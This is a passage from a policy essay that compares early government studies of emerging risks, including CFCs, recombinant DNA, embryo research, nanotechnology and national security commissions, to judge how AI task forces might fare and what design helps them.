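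The task force could finish in five months partly because the Department of Transportation had recently spent more than $20 million studying whether supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Airlines bought very few of those aircraft, but the models of the stratosphere from that research were ready when CFCs came under suspicion. Resources' *Negotiating agreements on global change* counts 17 years of policymaking leading to the treaty that eventually limited CFCs, which puts the start in 1970, four years before Molina and Rowland's paper.

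The best part of the IMOS report is its argument about when to act. Ozone levels vary so much naturally that only a fall of 5 to 10 per cent, lasting several years, would stand out. The expected loss was about 7 per cent, so officials who waited to measure it might have acted only after most of it had occurred. Even if all releases stopped, the loss would keep growing for about a decade, and recovery could take a century or more. The task force concluded that once officials had reasonable assurance of a delayed harm, they should treat it as if it were already occurring.

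The task force nevertheless recommended waiting for one more study. The National Academy of Sciences was due to report within a year, and the task force said that if the Academy agreed, regulators should start writing rules that could take effect by January 1978. The chemical industry accused the task force of prejudging the question. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, instead found the delay hard to justify, because the Academy, like the task force, was only reviewing existing research. He suspected the recommendation was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted proof. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had already put off answering the NRDC's petition until the task force reported, so campaigners now had to wait for a second study.

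In September 1976, the Academy reported that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but it saw little harm in taking two more years to decide. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, the Academy calculated that a two-year delay would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1 per cent. The Food and Drug Administration nonetheless proposed a ban within about a month, and on 17 March 1978 it issued final rules with the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first limit, on making CFCs for most sprays, took effect that October, as EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) announced.

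EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) gives the ban too much credit for cutting CFC use in American sprays by about 95 per cent, which removed nearly half of the country's total consumption. Bad publicity had already reduced world CFC use by about 15 per cent between 1974 and 1975, and the entire fall was in the United States. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who worked on the problem, recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that SC Johnson, Gillette and others advertised CFC-free products so successfully that almost every American company had switched before the ban.

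CFCs were easy to replace in sprays, since a pump or a roll-on could often do the job. American policymakers chose to start with uses that had ready substitutes and leave the harder ones until later, as Dialogue Earth explains. In 1978 the EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but its first limits on total production did not take effect until July 1989. Meanwhile companies used more CFCs for cooling, foam and solvents, and by 1985 American consumption had passed its pre-1974 level.

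In May 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The task force had not predicted this "ozone hole", because nobody had yet worked out the reactions on cloud particles in very cold polar air. Nobody who could have raised the alarm was watching for it, either. Scientists at Antarctic stations recorded a loss of about 20 per cent in 1981, according to Andersen and colleagues, but they did not publish the results at the time or check them with other stations.

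Governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna two months before the British paper came out. They used it to negotiate the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which committed about two dozen countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. As evidence of the damage grew, they moved the deadline for completely ending production in richer countries forward to 1996.

The ozone layer is now recovering, but data from a single year cannot prove it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. A year later, unusual weather made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency. Because of natural swings like this, the task force did not want to wait for a measurement.

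Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, simulated a world in which nobody gave a warning in 1974 and production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulation showed 17 per cent of the ozone gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. But growth at that rate would make production in 2065 almost 15 times the 1974 level, so the 67 per cent figure assumes that people would have watched the ozone layer collapse for decades without acting. Antarctic stations would probably have found the ozone hole in the 1980s whether or not the US government had formed a task force.

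The task force made a smaller contribution, since the petition, the boycotts and the Academy's study would all have gone ahead without it. It added a date and set out which agency could regulate which product. It also found that no agency had authority over car air conditioners or industrial uses, and urged Congress to pass the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress did in October 1976. Without this work, the spray ban might have come about a year later, which by the Academy's figures would hardly have affected the ozone layer. The ban may have mattered more through its effect on the treaty. American companies already faced limits that most of their European competitors did not, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international controls in 1986.

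### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They had no evidence either way.

In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to stop experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for an advisory committee, which NIH set up in October. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more tightly sealed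 laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

NIH turned these ideas into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, 20 months after it had created the committee. It needed no new law, because it could stop funding a laboratory that broke the rules. NIH could not enforce the rules on private companies, although most said they would comply. Some people distrusted rules that scientists had largely designed for themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined the subject. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in the next two years but passed none.

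Later evidence was reassuring. NIH scientists spliced the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely or never became infected, though the virus itself infected them easily. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval. The guidelines were easy to reverse because officials could amend them by publishing a notice, whereas they would have needed Congress to amend a statute.

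Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, argue that the meeting's voluntary approach made compliance easier because industry had already adopted many of the practices before the formal rules came. The dates don't fit this explanation well, since Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines. A more likely reason for the smooth start is that the academic biologists who had to follow the rules had helped write them.

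Since the experiments were mostly safe, the pause probably prevented no epidemic. It delayed some laboratories by seven months, and strict containment rules slowed others for years. But these precautions helped the field continue while people were frightened of it, and they may have averted a rigid law, although nobody can prove that Congress would otherwise have passed one. The organisers of Asilomar reached agreement partly by leaving out the hardest subjects, including biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and NIH's laboratory guidelines could not affect it.

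### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978. Doctors could now create more embryos than a patient needed, and no British law covered what researchers could do with the rest. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider the whole subject. It reported in July 1984.

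The committee's best-known proposal was to make it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line that is the first sign of a body's layout, appears at about day 15. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. Warnock accepted that biology alone could not settle when an embryo deserves protection. She wanted a fixed number because researchers, inspectors and the public could check it. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

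Parliament at first leaned towards the dissenters' view. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and his opponents stopped it only by using up the time for debate. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional college responded by setting up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit without any legal power. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next few years explaining the research to MPs. In April 1990, just after doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and its regulator began licensing in August 1991.

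The report took two years, and turning it into a working system took another seven. If Parliament had acted faster, it would probably have passed Powell's ban, so whether the delay was good depends on one's view of embryo research. The delay did give MPs time to see what the research could do, and they had a precise proposal in front of them throughout.

The United States offers a rough idea of what might have happened otherwise. In 1979, five years before Warnock, a federal Ethics Advisory Board proposed the same 14-day limit. Federal rules required the board to review any IVF research before the government could pay for it, but the government let the board lapse in 1980. The United States therefore funded no such research for more than a decade, while private clinics worked without a national regulator. The comparison is imperfect because abortion politics differed greatly between the two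 countries, but it does show that proposing a limit was not enough. In Britain, professional bodies applied the limit while they waited for legislation, and ministers eventually introduced a bill.

The 14-day limit has lasted well, partly because it restricted almost nothing for decades. Researchers could not keep embryos alive for anywhere near that long until 2016, when two teams reached about 13 days. The Act's wording held up less well because it described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning makes an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

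### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with parts a few billionths of a metre across. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described its best-known danger in a 1986 book, warning that tiny machines able to copy themselves might multiply out of control and consume the living world. People came to call this scenario "grey goo", and by the early 2000s the fear had reached newspapers and legislators.

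President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years, mainly to advance the technology. It also required officials to consider ethical and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the country's science academy, and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study, which they delivered in July 2004.

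The academies considered self-copying machines too remote to need rules. They were more worried about loose particles and tubes, which might reach parts of the body that larger pieces of the same chemical could not. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new substances, that independent scientists check them before companies put them in cosmetics, and that factories avoid releasing them until more was known. Drawing attention to these particles was probably the most useful thing the study did, because spending on defences against self-copying machines would have taught governments nothing about the dust in a factory.

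The concern had some basis. In 2008 researchers injected long, stiff carbon nanotubes into mice and saw early damage like that caused by asbestos. But governments were slow to collect information from companies. From 2006 to 2008 Britain ran a voluntary scheme for companies to report what they knew about their nanomaterials, and received only about a dozen submissions. The United States also tried a voluntary scheme, then made a one-off report compulsory in 2017. The European Union acted sooner on cosmetics, adopting rules in 2009 that, from July 2013, required companies to provide safety information and to put the word "nano" on the label.

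More than 20 years after the academies' study, the feared disasters have not occurred. People use nanoparticles in sunscreens, electronics and medicines, and the best-known claim of serious injury, involving seven workers in a badly ventilated Chinese factory, is disputed. The machines in Drexler's scenario still do not exist, so regulation cannot be the reason that disaster was avoided. Factories that handle nanotubes often limit exposure, so it is harder to tell whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. It is also too early to be certain, because asbestos diseases typically appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, and any similar diseases in people who worked with nanotubes in the 2000s might only now be starting to appear.

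Governments arguably studied nanotechnology too much for the harm it caused, though the studies cost little compared with the research budgets and delayed few products. Governments made a larger mistake when they asked companies for information without giving them a reason to provide it.

### Lead times

| Case | Study began | First main findings | First binding limits in force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
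| Recombinant DNA, United States | October 1974 | February 1975 | June 1976, for laboratories with NIH money | 1 year 8 months |
| CFC sprays, United States | January 1975 | June 1975 | October 1978 | 3 years 9 months |
| Embryo research, Britain | July 1982 | July 1984 | August 1991 | 9 years 1 month |
| Nanomaterials in cosmetics, Britain and the EU | June 2003 | July 2004 | July 2013 | 10 years 1 month |

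The length of time depends on the endpoint chosen. The CFC case took 14 years if it ends with the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in January 1989. The nanotechnology row runs from a British study to a European rule that had other origins, so it measures how long the public waited for the rule, not how long the academies' advice took to have an effect.

In all four cases, the study took up only about a tenth to a quarter of the total wait. Starting a task force six months sooner, or writing the report faster, would have saved little time if the later steps had still taken as long. The two quickest cases lost little time to legislation. NIH used its control of grants. The Food and Drug Administration already had authority over sprays for drugs and cosmetics, and the EPA carried out its part of the ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which was already before Congress when IMOS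 reported. Embryo research and cosmetics needed new legislation, which took years longer. This suggests that a task force should find out early which existing powers cover its subject, as IMOS did with the Justice Department's help. If none do, drafting legislation to create one may be more urgent than finishing the report.

Voluntary measures covered some of the gap. Berg's pause began at once, and the licensing authority for embryo research ran for six years. Circumstances helped both. Researchers depended on funders and on the good opinion of their colleagues, and British clinics knew that MPs had nearly banned their work. Companies that made nanomaterials, by contrast, had trade secrets to protect and faced no penalty for withholding information. The AI developers that signed the White House accord fall between these cases, because they also have secrets to protect but officials have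 already shown that the government can take a model off the market.

### How does AI differ?

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. Even the 20 months that NIH needed would be a long time in AI. Seven months after a model first took over the British institute's small, weakly defended test network, newer models were taking over its hardened one. Delay also matters more for AI than it did for CFCs, which built up so slowly that two more years hardly changed the forecast for ozone. In AI, two years is several times as long as downloadable models take to match the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability that first appears inside one company could be available to anyone before a rule takes effect.

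A second problem is that only developers have seen the newest AI models, so a five-month review of published research would miss them. IMOS could do its job by reading published papers. Several scientists had independently calculated the likely ozone loss, and their answers agreed within a factor of two. In 1974 the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA were also doing the experiments, and they published their methods. Nanotechnology is closer to AI in this respect, which makes its empty reporting scheme a worrying precedent.

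AI also has far more military value than CFCs had. Andersen and colleagues describe how armed forces that depended on CFCs for some equipment came to see ozone loss as a security risk, dropped specifications that required the chemicals and helped develop replacements. The forces lost little by switching. A government that gave up a more capable AI system might lose an advantage in intelligence or cyberwarfare to a rival that kept its own, and the Soviet programme shows that scientists' restraint does little to stop a state that wants a weapon.

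Finally, the easiest rules to enforce applied to something a person could name or count. The American agencies could ban one family of gases as propellants without taking away people's deodorant, and inspectors could check the 14-day limit on embryo research by counting days. AI rules have no such simple object. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, as California's working group warned. The skill of finding flaws in a hospital's software can be used to repair it or to attack it, so banning the skill would also take away the defence. Regulators of nanomaterials also struggled to define what they were regulating. The EU settled on a recommended definition only in 2011, seven years after the British study, and it depended on the share of particles below a certain size, which laboratories found hard to measure.

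AI regulators have some advantages over those who regulated CFCs. Far fewer companies build frontier models today than made CFCs in 1975, when there were six producers in the United States and at least 48 abroad. Developers can also test a model before releasing it, while nobody could run a controlled experiment on the whole atmosphere.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

People who argue for early action often cite Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol, and people who argue against it often cite grey goo. These stories are well known because each had a memorable ending. The American Ethics Advisory Board proposed the same limit as Warnock, but few people outside the field have heard of it because nothing came of its proposal.

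Judging early studies by the famous cases can be badly misleading. Suppose governments commissioned 100 early studies and ten of them clearly improved policy. If historians wrote about eight of those ten but only five of the other 90, a reader who knew only the famous cases would see eight successes in 13. That reader would put the success rate at about 60 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

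Bias can work in the other direction too. When precautions prevent a harm, the warning can look foolish afterwards. Researchers who collect cases of ignored warnings will also find disasters more easily than the many times officials ignored a warning and nothing happened.

The verdict on the CFC case depends on when the case is taken to end. By 1979, an early study had led to a quick ban on CFC sprays. By 1985, American CFC use was back above its old level and there was a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Today the case is one of the great successes of environmental policy, but most of the credit belongs to a treaty signed 12 years after the task force reported. A fairer test requires choosing the commissions and the deadline before looking at the results, as some researchers do when they count how many recommendations governments adopt.

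## How often do commissions change policy?

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, avoided the bias towards famous cases by studying all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He included only temporary, purely advisory bodies that had at least one private citizen as a member and a deadline within four years. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Tama argued that such commissions achieve much more than their reputation suggests. Other researchers have reached more pessimistic conclusions, partly because they counted different things.

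### Fifty-one national security commissions

Tama measured each commission's influence by checking whether the government had adopted the commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (no effect) to five (very large).

The median score was 2.95, near the middle of the scale. The highest was 4.61, for the September 11 commission, and the lowest was 1.33, for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply from Tama.

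Commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch, or had a narrow mandate. Tama argues that a crisis makes politicians want reform but doesn't settle which reform, and a unanimous report from respected people in both parties gives them something to agree on. One exception is the September 11 commission, which got the highest score even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

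The finding about crises is hard to interpret, because governments change policy after an attack whether or not they have appointed a commission. Tama's case studies only partly solve this problem. Former Reagan officials told him that a 1983 commission on the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut had hastened the withdrawal of American troops from Lebanon by strengthening the position of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. But Weinberger already opposed the deployment and had sponsored the commission to advance reforms he favoured.

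The ratings also depend on very few people, between two and 20 for each commission, with a median of six. One of the reviewers, Loch Johnson, had worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission on the intelligence agencies, which scored 2.78. He objected that a commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. Johnson was defending his own commission, but he had found a case in which Tama's two measures give different results. With six raters, the gap would have closed if two of them had each given Aspin-Brown one more point.

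Amy Zegart, another political scientist, examined 12 commissions and task forces that studied American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. Most of them agreed that the agencies needed reorganising, but the government did little about it. Zegart asked whether officials had carried out the recommendations, while Tama asked only whether they had adopted them. Tama replied that a commission has usually closed by the time officials carry out its advice, so it cannot fairly be blamed if they fail to. That is a good defence of the commissioners, but a government deciding whether to appoint a task force needs to know whether its advice will be carried out. Zegart's period is also a closer comparison for most AI bodies, because it had no crisis large enough to force a reorganisation.

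Both studies covered only national security. The US government has created more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. Tama noted that commissions on domestic subjects might find it harder to get their advice onto the political agenda, but he expected that they too would often have a substantial effect after a crisis.

### British and Canadian inquiries

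The Institute for Government, a London think tank, reviewed the 68 British public inquiries that took place between 1990 and 2017. They cost £639 million and made more than 2,600 recommendations. The institute's *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* reports that parliamentary select committees fully followed up only six of the inquiries.

This figure measures scrutiny rather than influence, since ministers can adopt advice that no committee checks. The review credits inquiries with tighter gun control after the Dunblane school massacre and with a new body to investigate rail accidents. Emma Norris, who wrote the review, later told a UK Parliament committee that the government does implement recommendations, but that monitoring is ad hoc. The institute has since become more critical. In *Public inquiries*, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) write that inquiries are taking longer,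 costing more and too often failing to bring meaningful change.

Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, came closer to measuring influence in its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018). It examined ten inquiries, two from each of the five departments that had sponsored the most. Eight had made recommendations, 620 in total. The auditors estimated that the government accepted 45 per cent of the recommendations, accepted another 33 per cent partly or in principle, rejected 7 per cent, and gave no clear answer on the remaining 15 per cent.

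The 45 per cent acceptance rate is a poor guide to a typical inquiry, because 290 of the 620 recommendations came from one inquiry, into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The rate for the other seven inquiries could be anywhere from zero to about 85 per cent, depending on how many of those 290 the government accepted.

Ministers can also accept a recommendation and never carry it out. The auditors found readily accessible information on progress for only four of the eight inquiries. Williams (2026), in *Public inquiries*, describes the aftermath of an inquiry into abuse at Brook House, an immigration detention centre at Gatwick. A year after the inquiry ended, its chair, Kate Eves, said the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations. The BBC could not establish whether the government had accepted another 23, and found no information on five more.

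Governments sometimes ignore advice that turns out to have been important. The judge who investigated the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing complained that failings identified after the 2005 London bombings had happened again. According to the Institute for Government, the House of Lords found that the Mid Staffordshire scandal might have been averted if the government had followed the advice of a 2001 inquiry into a Bristol hospital. Like other collections of ignored warnings, these cases cannot show how often ignoring advice does harm.

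The government now publishes a record, *Public Inquiries*, of recommendations made since 2024, its response to each and its progress in carrying them out. The record began with the inquiries into infected blood and the Grenfell Tower fire. It should make the next count of implemented recommendations easier, although the government is reporting on its own progress.

Most of these inquiries investigated a disaster, and survivors and bereaved families pressed ministers to respond. An AI task force created before any disaster has no such group behind it, so ministers will probably find it easier to ignore. But a task force can usually avoid embarrassing anyone, while an inquiry often blames the government that has to respond to it.

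*Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* (Johns and Inwood, 2014) relies on expert judgement instead of counting recommendations. It collects case studies of ten landmark Canadian inquiries, on subjects such as health care, the blood supply and contaminated drinking water in Walkerton. The results ranged from "transformative and direct" change to "marginal and limited" effects, according to the Mowat Centre (2016), a policy institute in Toronto. Specialists can tell important reforms from trivial ones, a difference that is lost when recommendations are reduced to a percentage. But ten inquiries are too few to give a reliable rate, and landmark inquiries are a biased sample.

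The Mowat Centre also points out that a government may appoint a commission because it is already moving towards change, so the reform that follows might have happened without the commission. This problem affects every study of this kind.

### The Solarium Commission's yearly scores

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to find a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and Congress then told it to report on their progress every year. Its successor organisation has continued the count, so outsiders can follow one list over time. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives percentages for the first five years, which correspond to these numbers:

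| Year | Fully implemented | Partly or nearly implemented | Further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 (22%) | 11 | 53 |
| 2022 | 25 (30%) | 23 | 34 |
| 2023 | 33 (40%) | 23 | 26 |
| 2024 | 39 (48%) | 26 | 17 |
| 2025 | 29 (35%) | 28 | 25 |

Going by Tama's findings, this commission should have had little influence, because Congress created it, its subject was broad, and it was not a response to any single disaster. Yet the government had fully implemented nearly half of its recommendations within about four years. One reason is that four of the commissioners were serving members of Congress, who could put proposals into the annual defence bill, as NSCAI's supporters also did. The discovery in December 2020 of a Russian spying operation that used SolarWinds software also helped, as did a ransomware attack that shut down a major fuel pipeline the following May.

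In 2025 the number of fully implemented recommendations fell for the first time, by ten. The commission had wanted a stronger centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, and the Biden administration re-established one. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that the centre would close. The Trump administration also proposed cutting nearly 17 per cent from the budget of CISA, the cybersecurity agency the commission had wanted to strengthen. Other reforms survived, including the post of national cyber director, whose holder now helps run the White House's accord with AI companies.

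The successor organisation also campaigns for the recommendations it scores, so it has reasons to show both that the commission succeeded and that much remains to be done. It counts a recommendation as "implemented" if there has been a law, an executive order or some other definitive action, whether or not the action worked. The 2025 report also overstates progress on a longer list of 116 recommendations, which includes those from later papers. Ma writes that more than three-quarters are fully implemented or close to it, but the figures in the report's chart put the total at 79, or 68 per cent.

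### A plan that was ready before September 11

The scorers say that even the recommendations facing the greatest obstacles are ready for use if a crisis prompts action. The Hart-Rudman Commission produced the best-known example of a proposal that had to wait for such an opportunity. The Pentagon set up the commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, in 1998 to consider national security over the next 25 years. In January 2001 the commission warned that a direct attack on American soil was "likely over the next quarter-century". It proposed a homeland security agency that would combine FEMA, the federal disaster agency, with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol.

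*Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) describes how the press barely covered the report and the new administration largely ignored it. President George W. Bush and Vice-President Dick Cheney declined a briefing on the recommendations. A congressman introduced a bill to create the agency in March 2001, but it made no progress.

After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had previously shown little interest in the proposal, became its main champion. Bush at first preferred a small coordinating office in the White House and did not ask Congress for a full department until June 2002. He signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security that November, 22 months after the commission had reported.

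Tama thinks the department might not exist if the commission had not suggested it. He is probably right that the report helped, because it gave legislators a specific reform to demand when they were looking for one. But 14 months passed between the attacks and the law, which was enough time to design a department from scratch. The commission probably influenced what Congress chose more than how quickly it chose.

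The case also shows how much a commission's score can depend on luck. The law passed just within Tama's two-year limit. If the terrorists had struck a year later and Congress had taken as long to respond, the same proposal would have counted as a failure.

It is less clear whether the ready plan was a good one. It made sense for border control, where several agencies did overlapping jobs at the same ports. It was a poorer match for the intelligence failures before the attacks, because the CIA and the FBI both stayed outside the new department. The CIA had known that two of the future hijackers might enter the country, but it did not make sure that the FBI knew in time.

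Congress also created a much larger department than the commission had proposed, with 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. In 2003 GAO, Congress's auditor, put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes. The commission had wanted a stronger FEMA, but FEMA, now part of the department, responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The next year Congress restored some of FEMA's lost functions. The United States has not suffered another terrorist attack on the scale of 2001, but it also changed its airport security, intelligence work and military operations, so nobody can say how much credit the department deserves.

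### Why adoption is a poor measure of value

A task force's adoption rate can overstate its influence. If it makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts ten, the rate is 50 per cent. But if officials had already planned six of the ten, and a later government reverses one of the other four, the task force has produced only three lasting changes, or 15 per cent of what it recommended. Those three may make almost no difference if they are a website, a training course and an annual report.

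Tama found that most commissions' recommendations were old ideas. The September 11 commission's best-known proposal, a director of national intelligence, dated back at least to 1971. The commission gave the idea the political support it had lacked for more than 30 years, but Congress withheld much of the control over budgets and staff that the commissioners wanted the director to have. A researcher counting adopted recommendations has to decide whether to include this one.

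The Romanow commission on health care, one of the ten inquiries that Johns and Inwood compared, recommended a national health council in 2002. Canadian governments created one the next year, and the federal government stopped funding it in 2014. The recommendation would count as a success in a study that ended in 2010, but not in one limited to reforms that still existed in 2015.

Vague recommendations make it hard to tell whether a government has followed them. In May 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his team had made a bacterium controlled by a laboratory-built genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study synthetic biology. The commission reported that December with 18 recommendations and saw no need for a moratorium or new regulations. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, then tracked the government's response on a public scorecard.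 The commission had asked the White House to finish one review within 18 months, which is easy to check. Its calls for continuing public dialogue and a culture of responsibility among researchers are harder to score, because a scorer could count them as done after one conference or never.

Adoption rates can also miss some of a commission's influence. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a panel of senior figures from both parties, proposed a way to wind down the war, and Bush rejected most of its main ideas. Officials from Obama's presidential campaign later told Tama that they had deliberately based his plan for Iraq on the group's report. Obama took office more than two years after the report came out, which was too late to count in Tama's measure of adoption.

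Even an accurate record of which recommendations were adopted does not show whether they were good. Tama counts a panel on the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa as a success because it led to more money for embassy security. The spending was a sensible response to the bombings, but it did not prepare the country for an attack at home.

It would be more useful to choose a commission's two or three most important recommendations and ask what the government would have done without them, and whether they are still in effect ten years later. Few researchers have tried this on a large sample, because the first question requires a judgement about events that never happened. But choosing a few recommendations is realistic, since Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful.

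### What can a body created before a crisis expect?

An AI task force appointed before any disaster will probably have little effect on major policy at first. The American intelligence panels of the 1990s and Hart-Rudman's first eight months support this. The Solarium Commission shows that such a body can still get many measures adopted, especially if its members can add them to a bill Congress will pass anyway.

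These percentages cannot simply replace *q* in the earlier worked example, where studying a danger was better than regulating at once if the government had more than a 31 per cent chance of adopting the resulting plan in time. The British acceptance rate of 45 per cent is above that threshold, but it includes promises that governments did not keep. The Solarium Commission's rate was below the threshold in 2021, at 22 per cent, and above it by 2024. Both rates also count minor recommendations, which governments probably adopt more readily than costly ones, so the chance of adopting one expensive measure, such as compulsory testing of frontier models, is likely to be lower than either.

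The type of crisis matters as well. Hart and Rudman's plan was ready before the attacks of September 2001, but the government acted on it only afterwards, so it could help only against later attacks. An AI plan would have the same problem unless smaller incidents persuaded politicians to act first.

Early study can be a good investment even if governments adopt few of the recommendations. The commissions Tama studied cost an average of $3 million, so a single reform that prevented a serious disaster could justify the cost of many commissions that achieved nothing.

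## Why do task forces fail, and what design helps?

Some task forces fail because they never learn enough to give good advice. Others write a sensible report for politicians who only wanted to delay a decision, and some close before anyone has used their work.

### No access to the facts

By 2017, New York City agencies were using software to help place students in schools, choose buildings to inspect and assess risks to children. Few people outside the agencies knew which systems they had. In January 2018, a law created an Automated Decision Systems Task Force and gave it 18 months to recommend how the city should explain decisions made with this software, check them for discrimination and inform the public about the systems.

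Members from outside the government repeatedly asked which systems the agencies were using. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" by the task force's critics, many agencies resisted or gave only selective information about one system. The task force spent the autumn and winter mainly debating how to define an automated decision system. In April 2019, almost 11 months after the mayor named the members, its chairs told the city council that it still had no agreed definition, had not reviewed any of the city's own systems and did not plan to list them.

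The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described its difficulties in its final report that November. The law defined an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm that helped someone make a decision, which might include a spreadsheet an official used to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it missed nothing important, while others thought this would distract the city from the systems that mattered. Before members could see a real system, lawyers had to consider privacy, security and trade secrets. The members eventually reviewed four examples, from the police, fire, education and transport departments.

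These were real difficulties, but the members did not need a perfect definition to begin. A week after the April hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of city systems it had found in press reports and public documents. The task force could have started with the ten most important and used them to work out what the definition should cover. But it could not insist on seeing them, because the law let the city withhold anything that was proprietary or might interfere with police operations.

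The final report recommended a central office, public education and guidelines for agencies. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) found that some former members wished they had accomplished more. New York's mayor could have ordered his own agencies to cooperate, but he would have had no such authority over the private companies that build frontier models.

### Delay or preparation?

New York's task force began as part of a disclosure bill. In August 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. City officials objected that this could expose the systems to attack and let people game them. A later draft required a public list of systems and their purposes, and added a task force. The council then removed every disclosure requirement, kept the task force and passed the bill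 47 to 0.

The council had some reason to postpone Vacca's original proposal. A parent can learn little about a school placement from source code without the data and an explanation of how officials use the result, so a study might have led to a more useful rule. But the council did not need a study to require agencies to list their systems, and the task force needed that list first. A week after the task force's final report came out, another council member introduced a bill requiring annual reports on the systems agencies used. It became law in early 2022, more than four years after Vacca's proposal.

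The sponsors' motives don't reliably predict whether a study will cause delay. Newsom's working group looked like a way to stall AI regulation in California, yet he signed an AI law a year after asking for the group. More useful questions are what the study must find out before the government can decide, and whether simple measures can go ahead in the meantime. A body meant to prepare a decision also needs a named person who will make that decision, a date for it, and enough money and access to do the work. New York's task force had a deadline and reported to the mayor and council, but it had little access, its members were unpaid, and the council had no bill waiting for its advice.

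### Capture

An advisory body is captured when the industry it advises on controls its advice. Critics made this charge against the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board as soon as the department named its members in April 2024. The Board's job was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airlines.

Thirteen of the 22 members of the Department of Homeland Security's AI board listed in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Six came from universities, think tanks and non-profits, and three were public officials. "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement," said Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist,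 former Google researcher and critic of the large AI companies, according to The Stack.

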